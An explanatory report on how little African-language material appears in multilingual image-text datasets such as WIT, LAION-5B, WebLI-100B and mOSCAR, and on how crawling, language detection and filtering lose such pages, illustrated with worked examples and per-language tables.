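# African languages in multilingual image-text datasets: what is missing, how it weakens AI models, and who is harmed

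## Image-text data and Africa's languages

Multilingual image-text datasets are large collections of images paired with text in several languages. Developers use them to build and test vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and match them or produce text about them. Chatbots that name a plant from a photo and programs that describe pictures to blind users depend on this data. Most of the text is in English, and very little is in Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

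Amala is a soft, dark dough of yam flour that people in south-western Nigeria eat with soup. Someone in Ibadan could upload a photo of a plate of amala to a vision-language model and ask *Kí ni orúkọ oúnjẹ yìí?*, which is Yoruba for "What is the name of this food?", then ask again in English. The correct answer is the same single word both times. To answer the English question correctly, the model must have learned to connect the food's appearance with the name amala. To answer the Yoruba one, it must also know enough Yoruba to follow the question.

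In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. A native-language query is a question in the speaker's African language instead of English. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on about 500 questions about Nigerian photos, in both Yoruba and English. Gemma 3 27B, a Google open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), answered 18% correctly in English and 6% in Yoruba. Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well in either language, so the gap can close, at least for Yoruba.

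### Pairs, documents and their uses

An image-text pair is an image stored with text that belongs to it, such as the amala photo with the caption "Amala and ewedu soup, Ibadan". An interleaved document is a web page kept as a sequence of text passages and images in their original order. For example, a recipe page might have a paragraph on choosing yam flour, a photo of the flour, instructions for stirring and a photo of the finished plate. Splitting the page into pairs keeps only the photos that the cook captioned, along with their captions. An interleaved document keeps both photos and all the text in order, so a model can also learn from text that wasn't written as a caption. That could matter a good deal for a language in which few people write captions.

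Developers use this material to train models that match images with text, to train models that write about images, and to test both kinds.

A model learns to match photos with captions by comparing them. The developer feeds it a batch of pairs, perhaps four photos and their four captions, which makes sixteen possible combinations, four of them right. Training adjusts the model so that the four right combinations score high and the other twelve score low, then repeats this over millions of batches. The trained model can search photos by description or sort them into categories.

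Models that write captions are trained differently. The model receives a photo and predicts the caption word by word, and each wrong guess adjusts its parameters slightly. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) reports that most developers join a finished language model to a finished image model, and often freeze parts of both while they train the layers in between. A model's Yoruba therefore comes mostly from the text its language model was trained on, and the image-text data mainly teaches it to connect words with pictures. A model could fail on the amala question because it lacked enough of either kind of data.

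A model needs to be tested on data it has not trained on. The questions are either open-ended or multiple-choice, and a model that guesses blindly among four options still gets a quarter right. In one question from the Twi part of *Afri-MCQA*, the model has to identify a popular Ghanaian dish in a photo from Ghana. The options are jollof rice, waakye, fried rice and braised rice, each with chicken, so a model that recognises only "rice with chicken" has to guess.

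### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To score how well a caption fits a photo, a model turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing that sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

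Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives the amala photo the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, and gives three captions the following embeddings, also of length 5.

| Caption | Embedding | Sum of products with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A plate of amala", in English | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
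| The same caption in Yoruba | (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |
| "A red bus", in English | (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 / 25 = 0 |

Only direction counts. Doubling the English caption's embedding to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96.

The Yoruba row is the one to remember. The caption is accurate, and it scores lower only because this imaginary model has seen little Yoruba and places the sentence badly. Now suppose that someone building a dataset uses the model to clean it, and throws out every pair that scores under 0.7. The bus caption goes, as it should, and the Yoruba caption goes with it. (Actual scores between images and text run much lower than these, and so do the cut-offs, but the mechanism is the same.)

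Cosine similarity also helps researchers write tests. For *WorldCuisines*, Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) needed believable wrong answers to questions about photos of food. They made an embedding from each dish's name and description and computed its cosine similarity with every other dish in their collection. They then drew the wrong answers from the closest matches, taking two from the same narrow category of food, one from the same broad category, and one from anywhere in the collection.

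### Languages and speakers

Here, African languages are the languages native to Africa, plus Afrikaans, which grew out of Dutch in southern Africa, and Malagasy, whose ancestor came to Madagascar from Southeast Asia. English, French and Portuguese are excluded, though millions of Africans speak them. Arabic is counted separately because datasets cover its standard form well, and including it would make the continent's other languages look better covered than they are. Other counts use different definitions. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 734 papers on language technology, counts 2,271 African languages and dialects, including Arabic dialects, creoles and sign languages.

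Most of Africa's most widely spoken languages belong to two families. Niger-Congo covers much of the continent south of the Sahara and includes Yoruba, Igbo and several hundred Bantu languages, among them Zulu and Kinyarwanda. Some catalogues list only its core, under the name Atlantic-Congo. Afro-Asiatic covers the north and the Horn and includes Hausa, Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Arabic. A smaller grouping, Nilo-Saharan, runs from the Sahel to the upper Nile, though linguists dispute whether it is one family. Southern Africa also has several small families known for their click consonants.

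The speaker numbers below are estimates that Tonja and colleagues took from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, and include both first-language and second-language speakers.

| Language | Family and branch | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Afro-Asiatic, Chadic | 77 |
| Amharic | Afro-Asiatic, Ethio-Semitic | 57 |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo, Volta-Niger | 46 |
| Oromo | Afro-Asiatic, Cushitic | 37 |
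| Igbo | Niger-Congo, Volta-Niger | 31 |
| Zulu | Niger-Congo, Bantu | 28 |
| Somali | Afro-Asiatic, Cushitic | 22 |
| Kinyarwanda | Niger-Congo, Bantu | 18 |
| Setswana | Niger-Congo, Bantu | 14 |

Swahili is missing from the table only because the benchmark left it out. By most counts, it has enough speakers to rank near the top. The speaker figures are rough. Alabi and colleagues give Setswana 6 million speakers, while this table gives it 14 million, and second-language speakers probably account for much of the difference. The rows can't be added to get a total number of people, because someone who speaks both Hausa and Yoruba is counted in both.

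### Spoken by millions, written by fewer

Many of these languages are mainly spoken. *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an account of *Afri-MCQA* published by MBZUAI, its lead author's university in Abu Dhabi, notes that people who can read often learned in a language such as English or French. This is largely because of schooling. Colonial governments ran schools and offices in their own languages, and many states kept those languages after independence, so a child may speak Yoruba at home but do nearly all reading and writing in English. Amharic is one exception, with its own script, a long written tradition and a place in Ethiopian government and schools.

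Spelling is another difficulty. Yoruba distinguishes words by tone, and careful writers mark the tones. For example, *ọkọ* means "husband", *ọkọ́* means "hoe" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle". Many people leave the marks off when they type, so the three words look the same. People also mix languages as they write. Even in the hand-made Twi questions of *Afri-MCQA*, the question about a washing powder uses the English word "powder", and two of its four possible answers are "Strawberry" and "Vanilla".

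As a result, a Yoruba speaker who posts a photo of amala may well caption it in English, so the photo reaches the web without Yoruba text. Some researchers have worked around this by recording speech. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025), a review of the field, describes YFACC, which pairs 6,000 Flickr photos with spoken Yoruba captions.

This is how a language with tens of millions of speakers can still be low-resource, meaning that it has little digital text, speech or labelled data. A scale introduced in 2020 sorts languages by available data into six classes, from 0 ("left behind") to 5 ("winners"). Winata and colleagues list standard Arabic in class 5 and Yoruba in class 2. They list Czech in class 4, though it has roughly a quarter of Yoruba's speakers.

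Data volume may be too narrow a measure of whether a language is low-resource. Alabi and colleagues cite an argument that the label should also reflect other resources and social and political conditions, and their own counts lend it some support. Afrikaans (7.3 million speakers), Tswana, Pedi and Tsonga (2.5 million), all official languages of South Africa, rank among the twenty most studied African languages, ahead of languages with far more speakers. Institutions and funding seem to matter more than the number of speakers. Over 70% of the languages and dialects in the survey appear in fewer than five papers.

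### Absent, thin or translated

A dataset can fail a language in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

A dataset may not include a language at all. *WorldCuisines* covers 30 languages and dialects, and Yoruba is the only African language among them. It leaves out Hausa, which has 77 million speakers, so a model's average score on the test does not measure how well it handles Hausa. A language may be missing because nobody put text in it online, or because the text exists but the collectors lost it, for instance when language identification (the automatic labelling of the language of text or speech) mistook it for another language.

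Pictures are missing too. *The World Wide recipe* (2024) collected 765 dishes from people around the world, with names in 131 local languages. CISPA, a German research centre whose researcher Àfọ̀njá worked on the project, reports that more than half of the dishes do not appear in the internet-collected datasets the team checked. A model trained without pictures of a dish cannot name it in any language, including English.

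A language may also be included but have little data. *Afri-MCQA*, now the broadest test of its kind for Africa, has about 500 questions per language, and Tonja and colleagues warn against training on it because a model would probably memorise such a small set. Small datasets often rely on very few speakers. *Afri-MCQA*'s records list one annotator for each language. A single native speaker, aged between 16 and 25, translated the Yoruba questions in *WorldCuisines*, so the translations reflect one person's dialect, age and phrasing.

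The last possibility is that a language is present only as translated text about foreign images. This is the hardest to spot because the totals are large. Winata and colleagues made the more than one million training questions in *WorldCuisines* by combining 6,045 images with a small set of question templates, which they wrote in English and had native speakers translate. They included only dishes with their own page on English Wikipedia, and most of the food is from Asia, Europe and North America. They acknowledge that relying on English Wikipedia limits their coverage of some regions. Where a dish had no name in the target language, they used the English name. A Yoruba speaker might recognise only the grammar of such a question.

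Manea and Libovický give a good reason to build tests this way. When the images stay the same and the texts are exact translations, a lower score in one language reflects the language and not a harder set of questions. Two-thirds of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed rely on translation. However, they note that translated text may not represent the cultures in which people speak the language. Their example is the word "home", which might make a German reader picture a gabled roof with clay tiles and geraniums in the window. A Yoruba translation of a caption for that house can be correct in every word and still not represent Yoruba speakers' culture. Back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back again to check how much of the meaning survives, would not detect this problem because it compares only the texts and ignores the image.

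*AFRICAPTION* (2025) offers 8,000 image-text samples in 20 African languages and English, a small number for so many languages. The paper ends by calling for images and descriptions specific to African cultures.

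## How much African-language material the large web datasets hold

Teams that build large image-text datasets usually start from Wikipedia or Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies web pages every month and lets anyone download them. They extract the images and nearby text, label the language of each text and discard whatever looks useless. Some teams publish how much they kept in each language.

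### Wikipedia: three African languages out of 108

For *WIT*, Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) went through about 124 million Wikipedia pages in 279 languages and collected 37.6 million examples in 108 languages, each an image with at least one piece of text that describes it. Newer web collections are much larger, but developers still use WIT. For example, 488,000 of the training pairs for *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026), a model that matches images with text in Southeast Asian languages, came from WIT.

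The dataset included a language only if it had at least 12,000 examples. Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Amharic all had Wikipedias in 2021, but none had enough examples. Three African languages besides Arabic qualified.

| Language | Examples in WIT | Examples with a caption under the image |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 94,960 | 47,820 |
| Swahili | 29,358 | 22,425 |
| Malagasy | 21,655 | 5,141 |
| Total | 145,973 | 75,386 |

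Together they make up 0.39% of WIT, and Afrikaans accounts for about two-thirds of that.

The right-hand column is the safer count. WIT's text comes from three places: the caption under a picture, the hidden description for screen readers, and the description on the picture's page at Wikimedia, which stores Wikipedia's images. The Wikimedia description stays the same wherever the picture appears, so a picture in a Malagasy article can have an English description. Three-quarters of the Malagasy examples have no caption under the image, and some of those probably contain no Malagasy.

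The amount of Wikipedia material in a language also depends more on volunteers' efforts than on the number of speakers. WIT includes four invented languages (Esperanto, Volapük, Ido and Interlingua), which together have about 360,000 examples, two and a half times the African total. Volapük, a nineteenth-century invention that hardly anyone speaks, has 30,878 examples, slightly more than Swahili.

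### Billions of pairs, few figures by language

Wikipedia is small, so developers turned to the wider web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs collected from Common Crawl. About 2.32 billion have English text, and 2.26 billion have text in more than 100 other languages. For the remaining 1.27 billion, software could not clearly identify the language.

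Their summary of the multilingual part gives shares for only its five largest languages: Russian (10.6%), French (7.4%), German and Spanish (6.6% each) and Chinese (6.3%). The remaining pairs, about 1.4 billion, are in a hundred or so other languages, without separate figures for Swahili or Hausa. It is also unclear how much African text is among the unidentified pairs. A random sample of those contained mostly short names of products and places. A caption that reads "Amala, Ibadan" would fit there, since it is the same in Yoruba and English.

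The datasheet for *LAION-5B* lists the caption's language among the details stored with each image-text pair, so someone with the files could do further counts by language. Those counts would be only as accurate as the language labels, which software assigned.

LAION-5B dates from 2022, but models trained on it are still in use. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) tested two of them in 13 languages. Three are labeled "low-resource" (Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish), and none of the 13 is an African language in the sense used here.

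*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes WebLI-100B, a Google DeepMind dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times larger than any previously reported. Its developers removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by language or quality, so its mix of languages should be fairly close to that of its source web pages.

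They give the share of pages for 35 languages, the ones in a standard captioning test. A selection:

| Language | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| English | 35.353% |
| Russian | 6.981% |
| Arabic | 1.258% |
| Hindi | 0.267% |
| Bengali | 0.113% |
| Swahili | 0.046% |
| Telugu | 0.036% |
| Maori | 0.001% |

Apart from Arabic, Swahili is the only African language among the 35. All other languages on the web share the remaining 4.7%, including Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba as well as Bulgarian, Slovak and Malay. The shortage extends beyond Africa. Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India, has a smaller share than Swahili.

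If Swahili's share of image-text pairs matches its 0.046% share of pages, a collection of 100 billion pairs holds 46 million Swahili pairs, while a random sample of one billion holds only 460,000. Collecting more of the web gives a model more Swahili to learn from, but there are still about 770 English pages for each Swahili page.

### mOSCAR, language by language

mOSCAR is the most useful dataset for counting because it has published figures for each language. Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built it from three 2023 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. It holds 303 million interleaved documents, with 1.15 billion images, in 163 languages. Each document counts only towards the language that makes up most of its text, so a mostly English page with a little Yoruba counts as English.

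Of the 163 languages, 27 are African.

| Language | Mainly spoken in | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | East Africa | 96,770 | 365,792 |
| Somali | Somalia, Ethiopia, Kenya | 58,151 | 209,905 |
| Afrikaans | South Africa, Namibia | 50,061 | 211,876 |
| Amharic | Ethiopia | 39,031 | 149,739 |
| Malagasy (Plateau) | Madagascar | 32,119 | 119,506 |
| Hausa | Nigeria, Niger | 21,850 | 81,141 |
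| Kinyarwanda | Rwanda | 20,381 | 108,280 |
| Rundi | Burundi | 17,798 | 55,060 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 13,620 | 80,748 |
| Zulu | South Africa | 13,089 | 73,167 |
| Nyanja (Chichewa) | Malawi, Zambia | 11,749 | 65,324 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria, Benin | 10,148 | 49,474 |
| Southern Sotho | Lesotho, South Africa | 7,474 | 41,714 |
| Shona | Zimbabwe | 7,400 | 41,385 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 7,089 | 41,672 |
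| Lingala | the two Congos | 6,304 | 41,400 |
| Kabyle | Algeria | 6,101 | 33,923 |
| Oromo (West Central) | Ethiopia | 3,399 | 9,071 |
| Bambara | Mali | 3,287 | 17,666 |
| Tigrinya | Eritrea, Ethiopia | 2,622 | 8,601 |
| Wolof | Senegal | 2,152 | 9,351 |
| Ganda | Uganda | 1,475 | 4,118 |
| Dinka (Southwestern) | South Sudan | 1,233 | 4,766 |
| Fulfulde (Nigerian) | Nigeria | 919 | 4,281 |
| Sango | Central African Republic | 724 | 4,564 |
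| Bemba | Zambia | 582 | 3,018 |
| Twi | Ghana | 286 | 2,041 |
| **All 27** | | **435,814** | **1,837,583** |

The 27 African languages together account for 0.14% of the documents and 0.16% of the images. English has 51.7 million documents, about 119 times as many.

The African share would be smaller than 0.14% if Futeral and colleagues had used all three snapshots for every language, because there would be far more English. To save computing time, they took the largest languages, including English, from only one snapshot, and took languages with fewer than a million documents, including the African ones, from all three.

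The African languages with the most documents are mostly ones that a state uses for government. Swahili, Somali, Amharic and Malagasy are national languages of government and schooling, and Afrikaans has long had newspapers, universities and publishers. Together, these five languages account for 63% of the African-language documents. Hausa has more than twice as many speakers as Malagasy but fewer documents. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, where the federal government works in English, and people tend to write in the language of their schooling.

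The African share of mOSCAR depends heavily on whether Arabic is counted. The dataset has 3.8 million documents in standard Arabic and about 885,000 in the Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian varieties, which is twice as many as in the 27 African languages combined. Counting all of these as African would raise the continent's share to about 1.7%, twelve times the share of the 27 languages alone.

### What is missing from the list

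mOSCAR does not list Setswana, Kikuyu, Ewe, Luo, Tsonga, Northern Sotho, Swati, Fon, Mossi, Umbundu or Nigerian Pidgin. Several of these languages have millions of speakers.

South Africa's government recognises and funds many languages, and ten of its official spoken languages are African in the sense used here. mOSCAR has only four of them: Afrikaans, Xhosa, Zulu and Southern Sotho. The six missing languages include Setswana, Northern Sotho (also called Pedi) and Tsonga, even though researchers pay attention to all three.

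A language missing from the final dataset may still have had pages in the archive. Futeral and colleagues used software that can recognise 201 languages, and 163 remained at the end, so some were lost during processing.

When a dataset lacks a language, it may also lack some subjects. Futeral and colleagues sorted samples of documents into topics and found that some topics appeared in only one language. The Hindi pages had a topic on festivals such as Dussehra, and their jewellery pages mentioned the mangalsutra, a wedding necklace. The Albanian pages had a topic on Islam, while the English pages had one on Christianity. English pages are therefore unlikely to fully replace missing pages in Ewe or Kikuyu.

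The evidence from the images themselves is weaker. The team scored sets of images for variety, and a mix from 50 languages scored 54.8, against 52.4 for images from English pages alone. The uncertainty on the mixed score was 2.3, almost as large as the difference. Images are also easier to reuse across languages than text, and many Africans publish photos on English and French pages, so those photos count as English or French data.

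### Images per speaker

The mOSCAR dataset has 1,003,522 images for Icelandic and 365,792 for Swahili. Fewer than 400,000 people speak Icelandic, so it has more than 2.5 images per speaker. Estimates of the number of Swahili speakers range from about 80 million to 200 million, depending on how many second-language speakers they include, so Swahili has one image for every 220 to 550 speakers. Even using the lowest estimate, Icelandic has over 500 times as many images per speaker.

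The same division works for the languages whose speaker numbers Tonja and colleagues list.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Images in mOSCAR | Images per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | under 0.4 | 1,003,522 | over 2,500 |
| Somali | 22 | 209,905 | 9.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 18 | 108,280 | 6.0 |
| Swahili | 80–200 | 365,792 | 1.8–4.6 |
| Amharic | 57 | 149,739 | 2.6 |
| Zulu | 28 | 73,167 | 2.6 |
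| Igbo | 31 | 41,672 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba | 46 | 49,474 | 1.1 |
| Hausa | 77 | 81,141 | 1.1 |
| Oromo | 37 | 9,071 | 0.2 |
| Setswana | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The Oromo figure is slightly misleading because mOSCAR's row covers only the West Central variety, while the 37 million speakers may include those of other varieties. Even so, the gap between Oromo and Somali, two related languages of the Horn of Africa, is about fortyfold. This may be partly because Ethiopian governments kept Oromo out of schools and print for much of the twentieth century.

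The number of images per speaker is a better measure of fairness than of how good a model will be. A model needs enough examples to learn a language, and that amount depends on the language and the model, not on how many people speak it. Total images therefore matter more for quality. The totals for Icelandic and Swahili differ by less than threefold, but Hausa has about a twelfth as many images as Icelandic, and Oromo has less than a hundredth. The number of speakers affects how many people get worse service when the data falls short.

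### Why "covers 163 languages" says little

Languages that count equally toward a dataset's language total can have very different amounts of text. In mOSCAR, Twi has 286 documents, the fewest of any language. They contain about 78,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words into which a model splits text), which is less text than an ordinary novel. Ten languages hold two-thirds of all the documents in mOSCAR: English, Spanish, German, French, Dutch, Russian, Polish, Japanese, Italian and Vietnamese.

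Setting a minimum size shows how quickly the African languages disappear.

| Minimum documents | Languages in mOSCAR that qualify | African languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 163 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 154 | 23 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 119 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 75 | 3 |
| 200,000 | 56 | 0 |

A developer who wants at least 200,000 documents per language could still advertise a model for 56 languages, none of them African. Futeral and colleagues trained their demonstration model on 43 languages, about a quarter of the dataset's headline number.

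Language counts also depend on how people define a language. WIT's 108 languages include Serbian twice, once for each alphabet, and Chinese and Belarusian twice each. mOSCAR's 163 include eight varieties of Arabic. These choices may make sense for a developer, since the text does differ, but they raise the total without adding a language from a new place.

The small counts may be too high. Sardinian, which has around a million speakers, has 2.2 million images in mOSCAR, more than all 27 African languages put together. That is hard to believe. Sardinian documents average about 200 tokens, compared with about 550 for both Swahili and Icelandic, so many of them may be scraps of text in other languages that the software mislabelled. Wolof documents are shorter still, at about 170 tokens, and Twi's average about 270. Short documents are not proof of errors, but a few hundred mislabelled pages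 would be trivial in the English total and could be most of the Twi one. (A smaller slip in the published table puts Ganda, a Bantu language, in the Afro-Asiatic family.)

Datasets for "low-resource" languages do not necessarily help African languages. *MELLA* (2025) applies the term to the eight languages it covers: Arabic, Czech, Hungarian, Korean, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. Existing image-text datasets do underrepresent these languages compared with English, but Russian has 15.8 million documents in mOSCAR, about 36 times as many as the 27 African languages combined.

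Newer datasets have the same problem with headline numbers. *ImgMT* (2026), which tests how well models translate the text inside pictures, covers 129 languages and has 35,612 pairs of images that differ only in the language of their text. English appears in about 5,000 of the pairs, Spanish in 3,500 and French in 3,300. The other 126 languages average fewer than 500 pairs each, and the smallest must have far fewer.

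### What a dedicated collection can find

All of mOSCAR's pages date from 2023 or earlier, and a team that focuses on particular languages can get much more from the same archive, Common Crawl. *Chitrakshara* (2026), an interleaved dataset built from it for Indian languages, has 50 million documents with 193 million images in 11 languages. Both figures are more than 100 times mOSCAR's totals for its 27 African languages.

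India's languages also seemed poorly represented in mOSCAR. Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, had 1.7 million images there, slightly fewer than the African languages combined. Eleven major Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Assamese, had about 900,000 documents between them. *Chitrakshara* has roughly 55 times as many documents, although its 11 languages may not be exactly the same ones, and it may be based on a search of more of the archive.

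Applying the same multiple to the 436,000 African-language documents would give about 24 million, nearly half as many as mOSCAR has in English. That is surely too optimistic for most of the 27 languages. Speakers of Sango or Bemba have probably written far fewer pages than speakers of Hindi, so a search would have fewer to find.

The outlook is better for Swahili. The page shares from Wang and colleagues suggest that WebLI-100B holds about 46 million Swahili pairs, more than 100 times mOSCAR's 365,792 Swahili images. Many of those pairs will be junk, because the team did not filter for quality, and mOSCAR drew on far fewer pages. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that mOSCAR holds a small part of the Swahili material on the web.

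## How languages are lost between the web and the dataset

A cook in Ibadan might run a small recipe site with a page that explains how to make amala, using four photos and fifteen paragraphs, nine in Yoruba and six in English. Before a model can learn from the page, a crawler has to find it, software has to recognise its language, and a dataset builder's filters have to let it through. The page can be lost at any of these stages, and for most of them nobody has published how often pages in African languages are lost.

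### Getting into the archive

Each month, Common Crawl's crawler starts from a list of seed sites and follows links outward, according to Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026). If no chain of links leads from a seed to the recipe page, the crawler never visits it. The crawler can easily miss a small Yoruba site that few other sites link to.

A site can also appear in one crawl and be missing from later ones. Researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a list of 30,000 Arabic sites found in its older archives. After quality checks, 19,001 remained, and only 46% of those appeared in any of the three latest crawls. Some had probably closed or moved. There is no equivalent figure for African-language sites, but they are fewer and probably have fewer links between them, so they seem unlikely to do better.

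*AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a report from the Data Science for Social Impact research group at the University of Pretoria, states that only 0.057% of the pages in the archive are in an African language. Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy of the archive, lists 2.30 billion pages in the January 2026 crawl. At that size, 0.057% is about 1.3 million pages.

The 0.057% figure comes from counting language labels assigned by software. Since 2018, Common Crawl has used CLD2, a free language detector that recognises 160 languages (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*). Only 28 of the languages it finds in the archive are African. CLD2 doesn't recognise Chokwe, which people speak in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, so it leaves Chokwe pages unlabelled or labels them as another language. Like mOSCAR, Common Crawl also counts each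 page only under its main language, so Yoruba text on a mainly English page isn't counted. The real African share could be higher than 0.057% because of such uncounted text, or lower because of pages that CLD2 wrongly labels as African.

### Getting the right label

The Pretoria group argues that much of the text that seemed to be missing was in the archive all along, under the wrong label. A Hausa page with an Arabic label, or a Chichewa forum post with an English one, never reaches a developer who asks for Hausa or Chichewa. (The Hausa case is easy to picture, since some people write Hausa in Arabic script.)

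Many language detectors compare short runs of letters in a text with labelled samples of each language. For African languages, those samples are mostly scripture. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AfroScope*, found that religious text makes up 73% of the training sentences for GlotLID, which covers nearly 1,900 languages, and 95% for AfroLID, which covers about 500 African languages. A recipe for amala, typed without tone marks and with a few English words for the kitchen equipment, looks little like a Bible translation, so a detector may misidentify its language. When a detector doesn't cover a language, text in that language is either discarded or labelled as a related one.

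*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language detectors work on ordinary web pages. More than 80 volunteers marked the lines written in their own languages on pages from Common Crawl, producing a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties.

The team scored eight detectors on F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a detector labels 100 lines as Hausa, and 80 of them are Hausa. Its precision is 80%. If the test contains 160 Hausa lines, the detector found half of them, so its recall is 50%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which here gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.62, or 62 on a 100-point scale. The scores below are averages in which each language counts equally, however many lines it has. The last column comes from Kwon and colleagues, who used only African text from the same test, in 25 languages.

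| Detector | Used by | All 109 languages | Languages the detector covers | African text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | Common Crawl | 49.5 | 79.3 (68 languages) | – |
| OpenLID | mOSCAR | 47.4 | 68.0 (76 languages) | 90.9 |
| GlotLID | Pretoria group | 60.4 | 68.6 (96 languages) | 94.3 |
| AfroLID | Pretoria group | 9.2 | 43.5 (23 languages) | 90.5 |

AfroLID's row is the strangest, with a score of 90.5 when all the text is African and 43.5, on much the same languages, when the test includes the rest of the web. This is probably because AfroLID has no label for English or French, so it has to assign every English or French line to an African language. A detector working on the web has to tell Zulu from Xhosa, which is already hard, and also tell both from everything else.

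Across billions of web pages, even a tiny error rate produces many mislabelled pages. In a larger test that pooled CommonLID with five other collections, GlotLID mislabelled about 0.02% of the text in other languages as a given African language. At that rate, 2.30 billion pages would produce 460,000 false pages per language, compared with 1.3 million pages for all the recognised African languages together. This is only a rough guide, because the web has a different mix of text from the test. GlotLID's mistakes included labelling an Uzbek line of birthday greetings as Hausa and a French line about a Calvin Klein magazine as Northern Sotho. A Northern Sotho dataset built this way could easily contain more French than Northern Sotho.

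Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GlotLID, a specialised language detector, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on African languages, using a sample of the pooled test. GlotLID scored 90.6 and GPT-5 scored 66.6. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 was less than two points behind. The Pretoria group also reports the 24-point gap between specialised detectors and the biggest general-purpose AI models, but wrongly attributes it to CommonLID. The comparison favours GlotLID somewhat, because the pooled test includes Bible translations and GlotLID learned many of its languages from the Bible. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5, a 2025 model, since the test. Few dataset builders would run a chatbot over billions of pages anyway, because of the cost.

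CommonLID probably makes all the detectors look better than they are. Volunteers could not search billions of pages for languages like Kikuyu, so the team used existing detectors to pick the pages, which left out text that none of them recognised. A June 2025 labelling event for African languages, which Common Crawl held with the Pretoria group and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, produced about 5,000 labelled documents. But some volunteers at the project's events had little to do because the detectors had found so few pages in their languages. The finished test has 16,455 lines of Hausa, 168 of Igbo and four of Zulu.

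The clean-up produced more direct evidence of mislabelling. The team used another detector to remove stray English lines, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin because the detector mistook too much of their text for English.

Better language detectors already exist. Kwon and colleagues trained theirs on a more varied mix of text in 640 African languages, and the best one scored 97.9 on their test of all 640. GlotLID scored 71.9, and OpenLID, which recognises only about 200 languages worldwide, scored 20.1. The test draws on the same sources as the training data for Kwon and colleagues' detectors, which gives them an advantage. On the African part of CommonLID, the improvement over GlotLID is smaller, from 94.3 to 96.7. The new detectors would probably help most with languages that the older ones don't list.

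### What mOSCAR's filters remove

For mOSCAR, Futeral and colleagues ran OpenLID on the archived pages instead of using CLD2's labels. They labelled each block of text separately and gave longer blocks more weight, so that an English "Subscribe" or "Cookies" button wouldn't cause a Yoruba page to be labelled English. The recipe page should be labelled Yoruba, as long as its paragraphs are of similar length.

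They also published what most of their filters removed, averaged over all languages. In order:

| Filter | What it removes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Page size | Pages under 500 bytes | 50% of documents |
| Page layout | Pages with fewer than 3 text blocks or more than 30 images | Not published |
| Text clean-up | Menus, adverts, blocks made mostly of digits or symbols | 55% of text blocks |
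| Adult content | Pages that match an English word pattern | 0.5% of documents |
| Text length | Pages with fewer than five text blocks and 300 characters | 70.6% of documents |
| Duplicates | Near-copies of another page in the same language | 19% of documents |
| Toxic words | Pages with two or more words from a list for that language | 0.47% to 2.13% of documents |
| Image rules | Tiny images, banners, logos | 13.6% of image addresses |
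| Image download | Images that the team could not retrieve | 45% of images |
| Image-text relevance | Text and images that don't match anything else on the page | 35% of text blocks, 10% of images |

The length rules cause most of the loss. Together with the removal of near-copies, they leave at most 12 of every 100 documents (0.50 × 0.294 × 0.81). The recipe page is long enough to be kept, but a page with one photo of amala and a one-line Yoruba caption is too short, even though it would make a good image-text pair.

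The published losses aren't broken down by language, so it is not known whether African pages fail the length rules more often than others. The closest evidence comes from the Pretoria group, which pooled 26.6 million documents of African text from existing collections, several of which other teams had already filtered. The group found that roughly nine million documents, about a third of the total, were too short to use. There is no English figure to compare this with.

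It also matters whether a filter measures length in bytes or characters. A plain English letter takes up one byte and an Amharic character takes three, so an Amharic page reaches 500 bytes with a third as many characters as an English page. The 300-character rule has the opposite effect. One Amharic character usually stands for a whole syllable, so an Amharic text must say more than an English text to reach 300 characters.

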